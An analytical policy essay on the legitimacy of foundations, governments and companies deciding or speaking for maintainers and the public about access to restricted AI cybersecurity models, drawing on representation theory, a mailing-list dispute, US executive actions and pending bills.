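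Most discussions of representation start from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* describes the four views she distinguished. The formal view concerns how representatives get their position (authorisation) and how constituents can punish them (accountability). On the symbolic view, a representative stands for people who accept him or her as their emblem. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people represented. The substantive view concerns what a representative does for them.

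Pitkin thought the formal view was incomplete because it sets no standard for a representative's conduct. An elected member who does nothing in office still holds the seat. She defined representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". She also assumed that the represented can judge for themselves and are not merely in someone's care.

On Pitkin's account, a representative has to respond to the people concerned as well as benefit them. A foundation that looked after maintainers very well without ever hearing from them would not be representing them. This requirement is more modest than the strictest demand for a mandate, which her account doesn't support because she denied that a vote or an appointment is enough.

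### Who may demand an answer

Akrites' founders and its critics could both call for accountability and mean different things by it. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) treats accountability as a right to judge others by accepted standards and punish failures. That right belongs to those who entrusted somebody with power under the delegation model, and to those affected by how it is used under the participation model.

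Their main example is the World Bank. Governments created and fund it, so under the delegation model it answers to them and, in practice, especially to the US Treasury. Under the participation model it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change. Akrites is in a similar position. Its member companies supply money and engineers and can withdraw both, while maintainers have to deal with its patches and deadlines.

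Neither model settles the matter alone. Grant and Keohane point out that multinational firms never received their power by delegation, so a theory based only on delegation leaves them out. Likewise, nobody delegated to Anthropic the power to choose who may use Mythos 5. But Grant and Keohane add that if being affected were enough to earn a say, everyone who buys petrol could take part in meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

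A spokesman can have a mandate without holding a vote on every decision. Grant and Keohane describe a trustee version of delegation, in which office-holders use their own judgement and may make unpopular decisions, provided these are within the powers of the office and serve its purpose. A foundation with a mandate to coordinate repairs could therefore act overnight and explain itself afterwards, so the need for speed is not a reason to reject a mandate.

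Grant and Keohane also list seven ways to hold the powerful to account without elections: through superiors, supervising organisations, funders, courts, markets, peers and public reputation. Akrites' members can hold it to account through its funding. Maintainers can damage its reputation by complaining in public, and those who hold copyright in their code may be able to go to court, but neither lets them replace its director or rewrite its rules.

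When people are too weak to punish those with power over them, a third party can sometimes do it for them. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this surrogate accountability in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). She defends it as a second-best that brings some of the benefits of ordinary accountability but is usually inferior to it.

The Linux Foundation could act as a surrogate for maintainers, for example by publicly leaving Glasswing if Anthropic treated them badly. Its threat to leave would be more believable if Anthropic were not also a donor to the foundation's security work and a founding member of Akrites. A surrogate that depends on the company it is supposed to punish has a reason to stay quiet, and maintainers would have no way to punish it for doing so.

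### Claims, audiences and silence

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and an audience may accept or reject, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a status that a body either has or lacks. In Saward's scheme, a maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a picture of some real people (the referent).

Zemlin's account of Glasswing fits the scheme. Zemlin was the maker and the foundation was the subject. The object was a picture of maintainers as overstretched people who would welcome free tools, and the referent was the actual maintainers, only some of whom fit that picture. The audience included AI developers and companies as well as maintainers.

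Saward is interested in the gap between a group and how a speaker portrays it. Constituents can "read back" a claim, which means disputing how it portrays them and asking what right the speaker has to say what they want. A claim can also silence them by making their own presence seem unnecessary. His example in *What's going on in representation?* is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans with no voice, that they had not asked him to, and that he hoped they were glad. Saward thinks such a claim may both draw attention to neglected needs and make it harder for the people who have them to be heard.

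Saward's view is more favourable to unelected spokesmen than the formal view, since acceptance can come after the claim. In *Making Representations* he says that the appropriate constituency must accept the claim, under certain conditions, and that theorists can't accept it on the constituency's behalf.

In practice, it is often people outside a group who accept someone as its representative. Salkin argues that an audience can turn someone into a group's representative even if the group never authorised it and the person never intended it. If Anthropic treats the Linux Foundation's opinion as the maintainers' opinion, the foundation becomes their representative in dealings with Anthropic, whatever it says about its own role. Townsend and Lupin note that a person may gain authority by taking on the role while nobody objects, but that outsiders sometimes listen to a spokesperson the group does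 not recognise.

Silence is poor evidence of acceptance in a scattered group. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 maintainers would dislike a proposed deadline, but only 80 of them hear about it in time and only four of those write to the developer. The developer may conclude from the four complaints that almost everyone agrees.

### Four questions to ask of a spokesman

These theories disagree about a good deal, but they suggest a short test for any body that speaks for others:

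1. Who authorised it?
2. Who can object, and does anyone have to respond?
3. Who can remove it or withdraw its authority?
4. Do the people it speaks for know that it does so?

People who don't know about a spokesman can't object or withdraw anything, so a "no" to the last question invalidates the answers to the two before it. A foundation that only advises hardly needs the test, but one that accepts or sets a deadline for maintainers should do well on all four questions.

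### The dispute on oss-security

In July and August 2026, some of the people concerned argued about these questions on oss-security, the mailing list where Perron described Akrites' procedure. Coopersmith's notice about GNOME's new deadline started the thread on 30 July. The next day Eli Schwartz, writing from an address at the Linux distribution Gentoo, claimed to have heard that Akrites would declare itself the maintainer of any project that did not fix its software "fast enough". Schwartz also complained about money, writing that volunteers had gone without financial support for 20 years and that the foundation would now take a copy of their project and "fix it without you".

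Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, another distribution, asked where Akrites had said so. David Wheeler replied on 3 August with the text of the announcement. The announcement promises that repairs will return to each project on its maintainers' terms, and it limits the last-resort role to packages with no active maintainer. Wheeler disclosed that he worked at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, and did not speak for it.

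Wheeler was right about the wording and Schwartz's version was wrong, but the reply moved the dispute to the word "active". Sebastian Pipping asked for an official answer on how many weeks without a fix, or without any change to the code, would make a maintainer inactive. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer whom Zemlin had cited, suggested that a post by Alpha-Omega might explain the method. Perron's message for Akrites later that day dealt with disclosure and did not define "active". If the period for counting a maintainer as inactive is short enough, Schwartz's fear could prove partly true without any change to the announcement.

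Emily Shepherd objected to an organisation taking over even a truly abandoned project. She argued that an absent maintainer keeps the copyright, and that a licence may let others publish modified copies without letting them use the project's name. She could not see how an organisation "unilaterally declaring themselves a maintainer of last resort" would turn out well.

Aaron Rainbolt thought this was a quibble. He pointed to cJSON, an unmaintained library in which people using AI had found many flaws, which would stay unfixed for every user unless somebody stepped in. If a licence required a new name, Akrites could choose one, as the Linux Foundation had done with Valkey, its renamed copy of the database Redis, after Redis changed its licence. The original project could still complain if it disliked the use of its name.

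Shepherd and Rainbolt were arguing about different permissions. An open-source licence gives anyone consent in advance to copy the code, repair it and publish the result, usually with a few conditions. Akrites therefore needs no further permission to repair cJSON for its users. The licence doesn't appoint Akrites to run the original project, still less to tell an AI developer what the project's authors want. Rainbolt's argument justifies the repair, while Shepherd's is strongest as an objection to the title. Calling the result "an emergency version by Akrites" would satisfy most of both arguments.

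His last safeguard, that the original project can complain, is weak in the cases where Akrites would use it, because somebody who hasn't looked at a project for years probably won't notice a new version either. If the maintainer has gone for good, there may be no wish left to override, and users' interests should count for more. That is a reason to set a high, published threshold for "inactive" and to let a returning maintainer take the project back.

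The more pressing question for active maintainers was when they would hear about a flaw. Perron had promised to try to involve them early, but also to have a patch ready before any disclosure. Jan Schaumann asked whether those promises conflicted, or whether "disclosure" meant telling the public. He wanted maintainers to help write the patch. In his experience, writing it is rarely the hardest part, and it takes more work to produce a concrete description with a reproducible demonstration of the flaw. If he is right, a hub could judge itself by its finished patches when many maintainers would rather have a good demonstration and write their own, and it would learn this only by asking them.

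The exchange counts in Akrites' favour on one question of the test, because people objected in public and its director joined the discussion within days. It also shows how little consent Akrites had. Five weeks after the foundation announced it, experienced members of a security list were still relying on rumour. The few people who wrote were not a representative sample of maintainers, and neither Schwartz nor those who agreed with Wheeler had the authority to refuse or accept Akrites for everyone else.

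### Maintainers, small firms and the public

Maintainers are the easiest to ask of all the people a foundation might claim to speak for. Nobody has a complete list of them, but most active projects publish some way to reach the people in charge. Each project can consent to Akrites' help or refuse it, but no project can authorise a deadline for all the others.

Maintainers as a group did not authorise Akrites. The Linux Foundation and its partners set it up, and the Rust Foundation, the one nonprofit among the founding members, can't speak for people who write in other programming languages. Maintainers can object on public lists and reject a patch in their own project, but they can't remove Akrites' leadership, though the Linux Foundation's board elections may give them some indirect power.

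Even a good election would have trouble producing a single view among maintainers. The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz writes in *Who Is Open Source About?* (2026) that they "are not a monolith": some release code to advertise their skills, some to influence how others build software, and some to learn. A maintainer who values influence may hate to see an outside team take over a project, while another would gladly hand it on. A spokesman with a mandate would still have to report that division.

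Small firms are harder to reach through code because most of them write little of it. But they have owners and addresses, and some belong to a trade association, which can consult its members and which they can leave. An association could therefore hold a real mandate, though only for the firms that joined. No similar arrangement links small firms to Akrites. A dentist's office that runs a vulnerable program has probably never heard of Akrites, so the other three questions barely apply.

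Their interests also conflict, which would make it hard for one spokesman to represent them all. A small security company wants early notice of flaws so that it can compete with the large vendors inside Akrites. The dentist's office can't use early notice, and benefits if fewer people know about the flaws and patches install automatically. A body that claimed to speak for "small business" on who gets early warning would have to choose between them.

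The first problem with speaking for the public is defining who it is. Grant and Keohane argue that democracies can answer questions about accountability because law defines a public, but no such public exists worldwide. A flaw in widely used software may close a hospital in any country. The hospital's patients never authorised the Linux Foundation to speak for them, can't dismiss it, and mostly don't know of its role.

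Elected governments can claim a mandate that no foundation has, but only from their own citizens. Grant and Keohane warn that domestic democracy can serve voters at the expense of people abroad. The US directive of June 2026, which ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, is a clear case. Users in Lagos or Lisbon could object, but they could not vote against the officials who signed it.

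### If a group cannot vote

The main objection is that scattered groups can't give the permission the theory requires, because nobody can hold a valid election without a membership list. Developers will decide on access anyway, so if a foundation keeps quiet until it has a mandate, nobody will speak for maintainers, which is worse than having an imperfect spokesman.

The political theorist Laura Montanaro takes the demand for a mandate seriously. Her title *Who Elected Oxfam?* comes from a question *The Economist* asked in 2000 about the charity and other groups that claimed to act for the world's poor. The magazine doubted that these groups even knew what was good for the poor, since factories forced to raise labour standards may move elsewhere. Montanaro's thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, says that on most standard accounts the lack of formal authorisation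 and accountability makes such activity undemocratic "regardless of any good achieved".

She considers that too simple. Martin Luther King represented many Black Americans who had never elected him, and a theory that calls this illegitimate is probably wrong. Lacking a representative can also harm a group, because decision-makers then neglect or misunderstand its interests. In *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* she adds that a claim to speak for people who have not yet organised can give them something to accept or reject. The Loop's *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* also describes constituencies that recognise activists as speaking for them without having elected or formally delegated them.

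King is a difficult example for critics of the Linux Foundation, but it also helps them in one respect. A boycott or a march fails if people don't take part, so King's influence depended on continuing support from many of those he spoke for. The foundation's influence with Anthropic rests more on its corporate members, its hosting of important projects and its ability to distribute money. It would keep much of that influence even if many volunteers disapproved. Montanaro identifies a similar danger, that the duties of self-appointed representatives may shift towards the donors who fund them.

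A mandate rule would also exclude less than the objection suggests. Salkin lists five goods that unelected representatives can bring to overlooked groups: voicing neglected interests, making the group visible, helping its members see a common cause, carrying messages to lawmakers, and negotiating for the group. Only negotiation has to involve concessions on other people's behalf. The Linux Foundation, for example, can tell Anthropic that 12 projects asked for fewer reports and three asked for more, name the projects that consent to it, and add its own opinion. This conveys maintainers' views without claiming that they have agreed to anything.

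An unauthorised spokesman can also leave a group unheard, and silence is not always the only alternative. Once a developer has "consulted the community" by calling a foundation, it has less reason to call anybody else, which is the silencing that Saward described. In 2000, ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, let scattered individual users elect some of its directors. Whether or not the election worked well, it was possible to hold one without a ready-made list of voters.

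The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford entry summarises, argues that people can rely less on punishing a representative if they choose one who already shares their aims, and if both sides then explain their reasons to each other. This suits open source fairly well, because many of the people who work on its security are or were maintainers. But somebody still has to choose the representative, and if an AI developer picks the maintainer it finds most agreeable, that person may share the developer's aims rather than those of other maintainers.

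The rule that nobody may speak for a group without a vote therefore seems too strict. The objection does not defeat a narrower rule, under which a body without a mandate may report, advise and argue but may not concede anything on the group's behalf. The body also takes on duties simply by speaking for the group. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, divides these into duties about how a representative treats the people represented and duties to advance their cause, and accepts that the two can conflict. For example, a foundation that secures good terms for maintainers in secret may advance their cause while treating them badly.

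AI developers can help ensure that spokesmen have a mandate, since an intermediary's power depends on developers' willingness to listen to it. Montanaro notes that the European Commission invites outside organisations into its decisions without requiring them to show that they represent anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI could require such evidence. If a foundation wanted to agree to a disclosure deadline, they could require it to show which projects had accepted the deadline. The deadline would then apply only to those projects, and GNOME would keep its 30-day deadline.

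## The case for public decision and the case for wide access

Supporters and critics of the Linux Foundation's role mostly assume that Anthropic and OpenAI will decide who gets a restricted model, and argue about who may speak for everyone else. Others reject that assumption. Some argue that access is a public matter and that an authority answerable to voters should decide it. Others argue that the rationing itself is the problem, since few defenders would need a spokesman if nearly all of them could use the model.

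### Why a fair rule turns political

Suppose a company wants to be fair and decides to give new models first to credible defenders of the common good. A hospital and a power company qualify easily. The cybersecurity agency of a government that jails journalists is a harder case. It protects hospitals, but it could use the same model to break into its critics' phones. Refusing the agency leaves patients in that country less safe, and giving it access endangers the critics.

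Under a rule that admits only democracies, the company would still have to decide how democratic a country must be, which of two rival governments speaks for it, and when an ally whose leaders are dismantling the courts should lose access. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how to measure democracy, so the company's security staff would have no agreed standard to apply when preparing a product launch.

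Rules that sound technical involve similar choices. Under its June criterion, Anthropic considered how many people an attack could affect. A list ranked by that number would put the only power grid in a country of 400,000 people near the bottom, although losing it would be a national disaster.

The argument from such cases is that any workable rule weighs harm to some people against harm to others. Experts can estimate the harms, but they can't determine from expertise alone whose harm counts for more. When people reasonably disagree about that, those who lose out have reason to accept the result only if they had some say in choosing who decides. Investors and directors choose the head of an AI company, and most of the people who bear the risk are neither. On this view, the company therefore isn't entitled to decide, however careful its staff are.

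The argument's claim that losers need a share in the choice is doubtful. Companies often decide who gets scarce goods without anyone expecting a public vote, as when a bank closes a rural branch. But the bank's customers can usually go elsewhere, whereas very few companies have models like Mythos 5, and those companies restrict them too. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't require officials to pick every user. A legislature could set the criteria, create a right of appeal and leave companies to process the applications, much as banks check their customers under money-laundering laws.

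Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* gives a more practical reason for public rules. Safeguards work only if every model with a dangerous ability has them, including Chinese open models, which will take regulation and negotiation. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits. The public did not elect these groups to speak for it either, but they were seeking power for elected officials rather than for themselves.

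### How far the US government has gone

The US government already takes part in access decisions, partly under published rules and partly through pressure. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that sets up a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or create any right that can be enforced in court.

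In principle a developer can decline, but officials had intervened before the order was issued. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the White House blocked Anthropic's proposal in the spring to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and limited computing capacity. Anthropic announced a larger expansion on the day of the order, and ten days later a government directive cut off access for every foreign national. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, took the directive as a reminder that the government can also require what companies offer voluntarily.

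RUSI describes the trend as securitisation, in which officials treat an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. It contrasts the US order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets a public body demand access to a model, but under a published law with defined powers. RUSI objects that outsiders can't see the American criteria or know what recourse an excluded party has. It doesn't object to government access itself.

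The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July. The Treasury runs it with the Department of War and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and tells software makers and infrastructure operators what to repair first. It is also meant to stop participants from scanning the same code twice. Like Akrites, it handles the flaws that are found and does not decide who may use a model.

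Open-source projects have an unclear place in Gold Eagle. The White House's launch statement (2026) credited "open-source software partners" with helping to build the system but named none. The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other unanswered questions: how the programme chooses software to test, how long participants may keep findings to themselves, and what they must do about a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by September Gold Eagle was disclosing flaws through VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform that Akrites also chose.

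A month after the launch, security experts disagreed about the clearinghouse in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, saw value in checking reports before they reach maintainers. But she thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target". Dan Lorenc of Chainguard welcomed a government role in telling operators about a flaw and what to do about it. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw no need for the scheme, because private efforts were working and Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness.

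The dangers of a single hub therefore remain under public ownership, but it adds one form of control. Congress can question Treasury officials in public and cut their budget, while maintainers can do neither to Akrites.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

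| Proposal | Leading sponsors | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

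The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described independent audits, incident reports and duties that vary with a developer's size. That version aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, whereas Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. The sponsors of the newer SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

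All three mainly address whether a model is safe enough to release. That is a different question from who should get a model that is too risky for the public but useful to defenders, although a regulator that can block a release might also decide this by approving some users and not others.

None of the three has a formal role for scattered, unorganised groups among its main features. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to giving outsiders some power. It could help a hospital claim compensation after a developer's model had damaged its systems, but it wouldn't help the hospital get access beforehand. A federal regulator would also normally have to publish draft rules and invite comments under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anyone may comment, but a volunteer has less time to do so than a company with a policy department. Decisions to admit individual applicants to an access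 programme might not go through that procedure.

None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The executive branch may act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An order issued six months earlier had said that it should not be read as a licensing scheme.

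### Governments on the outside

For most of the world, a public authority in Washington is about as remote as a company in San Francisco. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting on 23 April with the central bank, the national payments body and the country's computer emergency team. She told banks to coordinate their response to the threat from Mythos. In Singapore, the monetary authority summoned the heads of major banks. A minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to the model and should not count on early access to later ones. ORF Middle East points out that such authorities can't compel a private American company to give them what they think their financial systems need.

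Europe did somewhat better, but only after asking for access. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by early June Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its own cyber model. But outsiders wanted different things, and the Swiss financial regulator warned that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would itself be a risk to the whole financial system.

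A government's access doesn't automatically extend to its country's firms. The UK AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and published a test of it in April. But in May nobody had publicly named a company outside the United States as a Glasswing member, so British banks had no announced way to get access. Their American competitor JPMorganChase had been a launch partner.

Anthropic's June expansion added more foreign partners, but the directive that followed showed that a place in the programme guaranteed little. Chatham House says middle-sized powers can either align with the United States or China and hope for favours, or coordinate with one another. It prefers coordination, because countries that negotiate as a bloc can offer AI companies trust and stability. Such a bloc would itself be an intermediary, and a small member could reasonably ask how much say it had in the bloc's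 position.

### Whether a state represents the public better

An elected government does well on two of the four questions to ask of a spokesman, because its voters authorised it and can remove it. Courts can also check it, and a legislature can force it to explain itself. No foundation's constituents can count on these safeguards. A government can also compel a company to act, while the Linux Foundation can only persuade one.

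The US arrangement does less well on objection and awareness. Someone left off a list of trusted partners might never learn of the decision, can't see the classified threshold and gets no enforceable right from the order. Voters could punish the president at the next election, but AI access would be one issue among dozens. Small firms that can't afford to lobby a developer may also struggle to lobby a government department.

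States also have their own interests. The NSA breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence, so an unrepaired flaw can be useful to it. In 2017 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft said the attackers had used an exploit stolen from the NSA. The English patients whose care was disrupted had no vote on whether an American agency should keep that flaw for its own use.

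A government's self-interest gives people abroad some protection. If a maintainer in Brazil looks after code that runs in American hospitals, the United States has a good reason to give that person access. The June directive excluded such maintainers too, so it was badly drawn even as a measure meant to serve only Americans. But this reasoning covers only foreigners whose work Americans depend on, which leaves out a Brazilian hospital that runs different software.

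The argument for public authority is therefore much more convincing as a demand for published criteria, reasons for refusals and a right of appeal, all set by law, than as a defence of officials choosing in private who gets access. Much of American practice so far has involved such private choices by officials.

### The objection to rationing

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, objects to tiered access whether a company or a government runs it. It argues that an attacker can use a flaw only until somebody repairs it, while the repair is permanent. If a bank and a thief have the same model, the bank has the advantage, because it can scan its own source code continuously. Restricting the model takes that advantage from every defender who isn't given access, while attackers keep looking for other tools.

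R Street also argues that tiered access benefits large firms. Well-known companies entered Glasswing first, and many of them were also among the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Early members can then shape the industry's standard practice. If admission depends on favour, companies have a reason to move money from research to lawyers, lobbyists and public relations, and start-ups can't match that spending.

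R Street's evidence that attackers already have comparable models is weaker. It relies largely on Aisle, a start-up whose business is repairing flaws, which ran eight cheap open models on the relevant code. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. But Aisle had already chosen the code, and recognising a flaw in the right passage is much easier than finding that passage among millions of lines. R Street also cites a benchmark on which the publicly available Opus 4.6 reproduced 66.6 per cent of known flaws and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent. But the two models were much further apart at turning Firefox flaws into working exploits, and the restriction was mainly about that ability.

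A market would not include everyone either. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. At that ratio, a scan that costs $40 with a small model would cost about $1,000, which a bank could easily afford but a volunteer might not. R Street's example also applies best to organisations that write their own software. A hospital often has to wait for a supplier's patch and may be unable to switch off a system to install it.

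### Promote, manage or deny

A middle position is to decide which defenders should get which abilities. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who research AI and cybersecurity, helped coin "differential access" in a May 2025 report. The term means shaping access to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. The report describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

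| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | Lower-risk abilities | Everyone, or particular defenders whom the developer encourages with money and help | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage | Medium risk | Vetted users, in tiers | Slow and complex to run, and may widen the gap between rich and poor defenders |
| Deny by default | Abilities close to those of a state's hackers | A few selected defenders | Most defenders fall behind, and are unprepared if the model leaks |

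The scheme ranks defenders by how securely they can use a model and how much depends on them, so small businesses and the general public come last under managed access. They are supposed to benefit through "keystone defenders", such as makers of operating systems and security products, whose repairs reach many people. That may well be the most efficient order, but it means most people are protected only if the defenders ranked above them pass the protection on.

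In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) accept that managed access gains time but argue that developers are doing too little with that time. They compare managed access to a Covid lockdown, which helps only if vaccines follow. They write that China suppressed the virus early, but too few elderly people took its less potent vaccines, and a wave of deaths followed when restrictions ended. In their view, hospitals, water companies and ports could be similarly unprepared once dangerous models spread.

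One proposal is for governments to promote access in three stages. Officials would first choose which services and shared software need help soonest. AI developers, security firms and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools that a water company can use, and test them on copies of its control systems. Finally, engineers would install the tools on site, because an underfunded hospital can't hire people to do it. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals.

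This answers part of R Street's complaint, since it treats exclusion as a problem that takes money and staff as well as permission to solve. It also requires the government, or whoever does the choosing, to pick another set of winners.

### How long exclusion lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a restriction matters. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the best open models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Earlier, Ee and Kraprayoon put the general gap at about eight months, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cited three to seven months for Chinese models.

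With a lag of that length, open models would match Mythos Preview's April abilities between early October and early November. A maintainer whom Anthropic turned away in April would have waited about half a year for comparable help, and would then still have needed suitable hardware. Open models may take longer to match some abilities, because the lag is an overall estimate and can differ between skills. RUSI noted in the summer that closed models kept an advantage in the hardest reasoning about exploits.

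People can remain excluded from the frontier indefinitely, even though each capability eventually reaches them, because the frontier keeps moving. By November, the vetted few had Mythos 5 and GPT‑6 Cyber. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, someone six and a half months behind has about a third of the capability of those with access, since 2^(6.5/4) is roughly 3.1.

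The same lag limits how much a restriction can protect. Attackers can also download open models, without showing identification or having a developer watch for misuse. Wider release might also shorten the lag. As Just Security notes, Chinese developers have caught up partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, and a public model offers more outputs to copy.

### Weighing misuse against exclusion

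Suppose one applicant in 1,000 intends harm and vetting catches 95 per cent of them. A programme with 200 members would contain 0.01 attackers on average, and one with 200,000 members would contain ten. Monitoring might stop some of the ten, but one working exploit in widely used software can do a great deal of damage. Small programmes aren't safe either, since at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security.

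The harm from exclusion depends on who the 200 members are. If they maintain most of the software that everyone uses, their repairs also protect outsiders, and each further member adds less. If much of the danger comes from neglected packages and from hospitals that install patches late, a small programme does little to reduce it. Adding members wouldn't fix the late patching, but it would help with neglected packages if their maintainers joined.

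Wide access therefore makes most sense for finding and repairing flaws in one's own code, especially when open models will soon do the same. The case for restriction is strongest for exploit-building, in the months before open models catch up. Both companies' tiers already roughly follow this division. Somebody still has to decide where defensive work ends, so wide access reduces the need for a legitimate decision-maker but doesn't remove it.

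### Four disputed questions of fact

People who favour a single body, a mandate, public authority or wide access disagree partly about values. They also make different assumptions about how institutions behave, and evidence can test these:

1. **Do intermediaries answer to the people they speak for?** If maintainers can change what a foundation does, a single body is easier to defend even without a formal mandate. If only its corporate members can, critics have good reason to insist on one.
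2. **Do seats bring influence?** Supporters of a mandate usually want scattered groups to have a representative in the room, and a public authority could reserve places for them. Neither helps much if those representatives lack the votes, time or staff to change a decision.
3. **Does openness bring balance?** Supporters of wide access expect small parties to benefit when anyone may enter. Large firms might still dominate because they can afford to use the opportunity more, and the same could happen when a regulator invites public comments.
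4. **Do the benefits reach outsiders?** The case for one body acting without a vote relies on its results. If repairs quickly reach a dentist's office or a hospital abroad, exclusion from the model costs those users little. If they don't, the other three positions all gain support, though wide access would still leave out people who can't use the tools themselves.

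## Whom open-source foundations answer to

A foundation's bylaws show who can choose and remove its leaders. At the Linux Foundation, companies hold almost all of that power.

### The Linux Foundation's board

According to the Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024), the foundation is a mutual benefit corporation under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. That section covers trade associations and chambers of commerce, which promote their members' common business interests, while charities come under section 501(c)(3).

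Only paying organisations can be voting members of the Linux Foundation. Nonprofits and government bodies may join as Associates, without a vote, and individuals can't be members. The fees below are from the foundation's *Membership Agreement* (2020) and may have risen since.

| Who fills the seats | Annual fee | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum members, one seat each | $500,000 | Up to 20 |
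| Gold members, voting as a class | $100,000 | 3 |
| Silver members, voting as a class | $5,000 to $20,000, depending on staff numbers | 1 |
| The board itself, which appoints at-large directors | None | Up to 5 |

A full Linux Foundation board has 29 directors, 24 of whom come from member companies. Maintainers and other individuals elect none of them, but the board must give one at-large seat to a representative of the Technical Advisory Board, a group of Linux kernel developers, after hearing that group's advice. In a comment on LWN's *Zemlin on the Linux Foundation's by-law changes* (2016), the kernel developer Matthew Garrett explained that, at the time, developers at a conference social event elected the advisory board, its members chose a chair, and the chair by convention joined the foundation's board. Kernel developers therefore had an indirect voice, but the many other projects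 the foundation hosts have no reserved seat.

The bylaws also guarantee member companies a majority on the board, since their directors must always outnumber the at-large directors. Two-thirds of the directors can remove an at-large director without giving a reason. On a full board that takes 20 votes, which is the number the Platinum members have. A Platinum member can replace its own director at any time by written notice.

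Small firms do a little better than maintainers, because a company with fewer than 100 employees can join for $5,000 a year. But 1,000 such firms would elect only one director between them, while ten Platinum members paying the same total of $5 million a year would appoint ten.

None of this is improper, since a trade association is supposed to answer to its members, and companies that pay for shared work can reasonably expect to control the budget. Each project also has its own technical charter, so the board doesn't decide which patches go into Linux. But the board and the executive director it appoints are responsible for the foundation's own affairs, which include joining Glasswing and hosting Akrites.

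### The vote that individuals lost in 2016

Individuals used to have more say in the Linux Foundation. Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board* reported that people who paid $99 a year had elected two directors. They were officially affiliates and never had full voting rights, but the old bylaws let them recommend or appoint directors at large.

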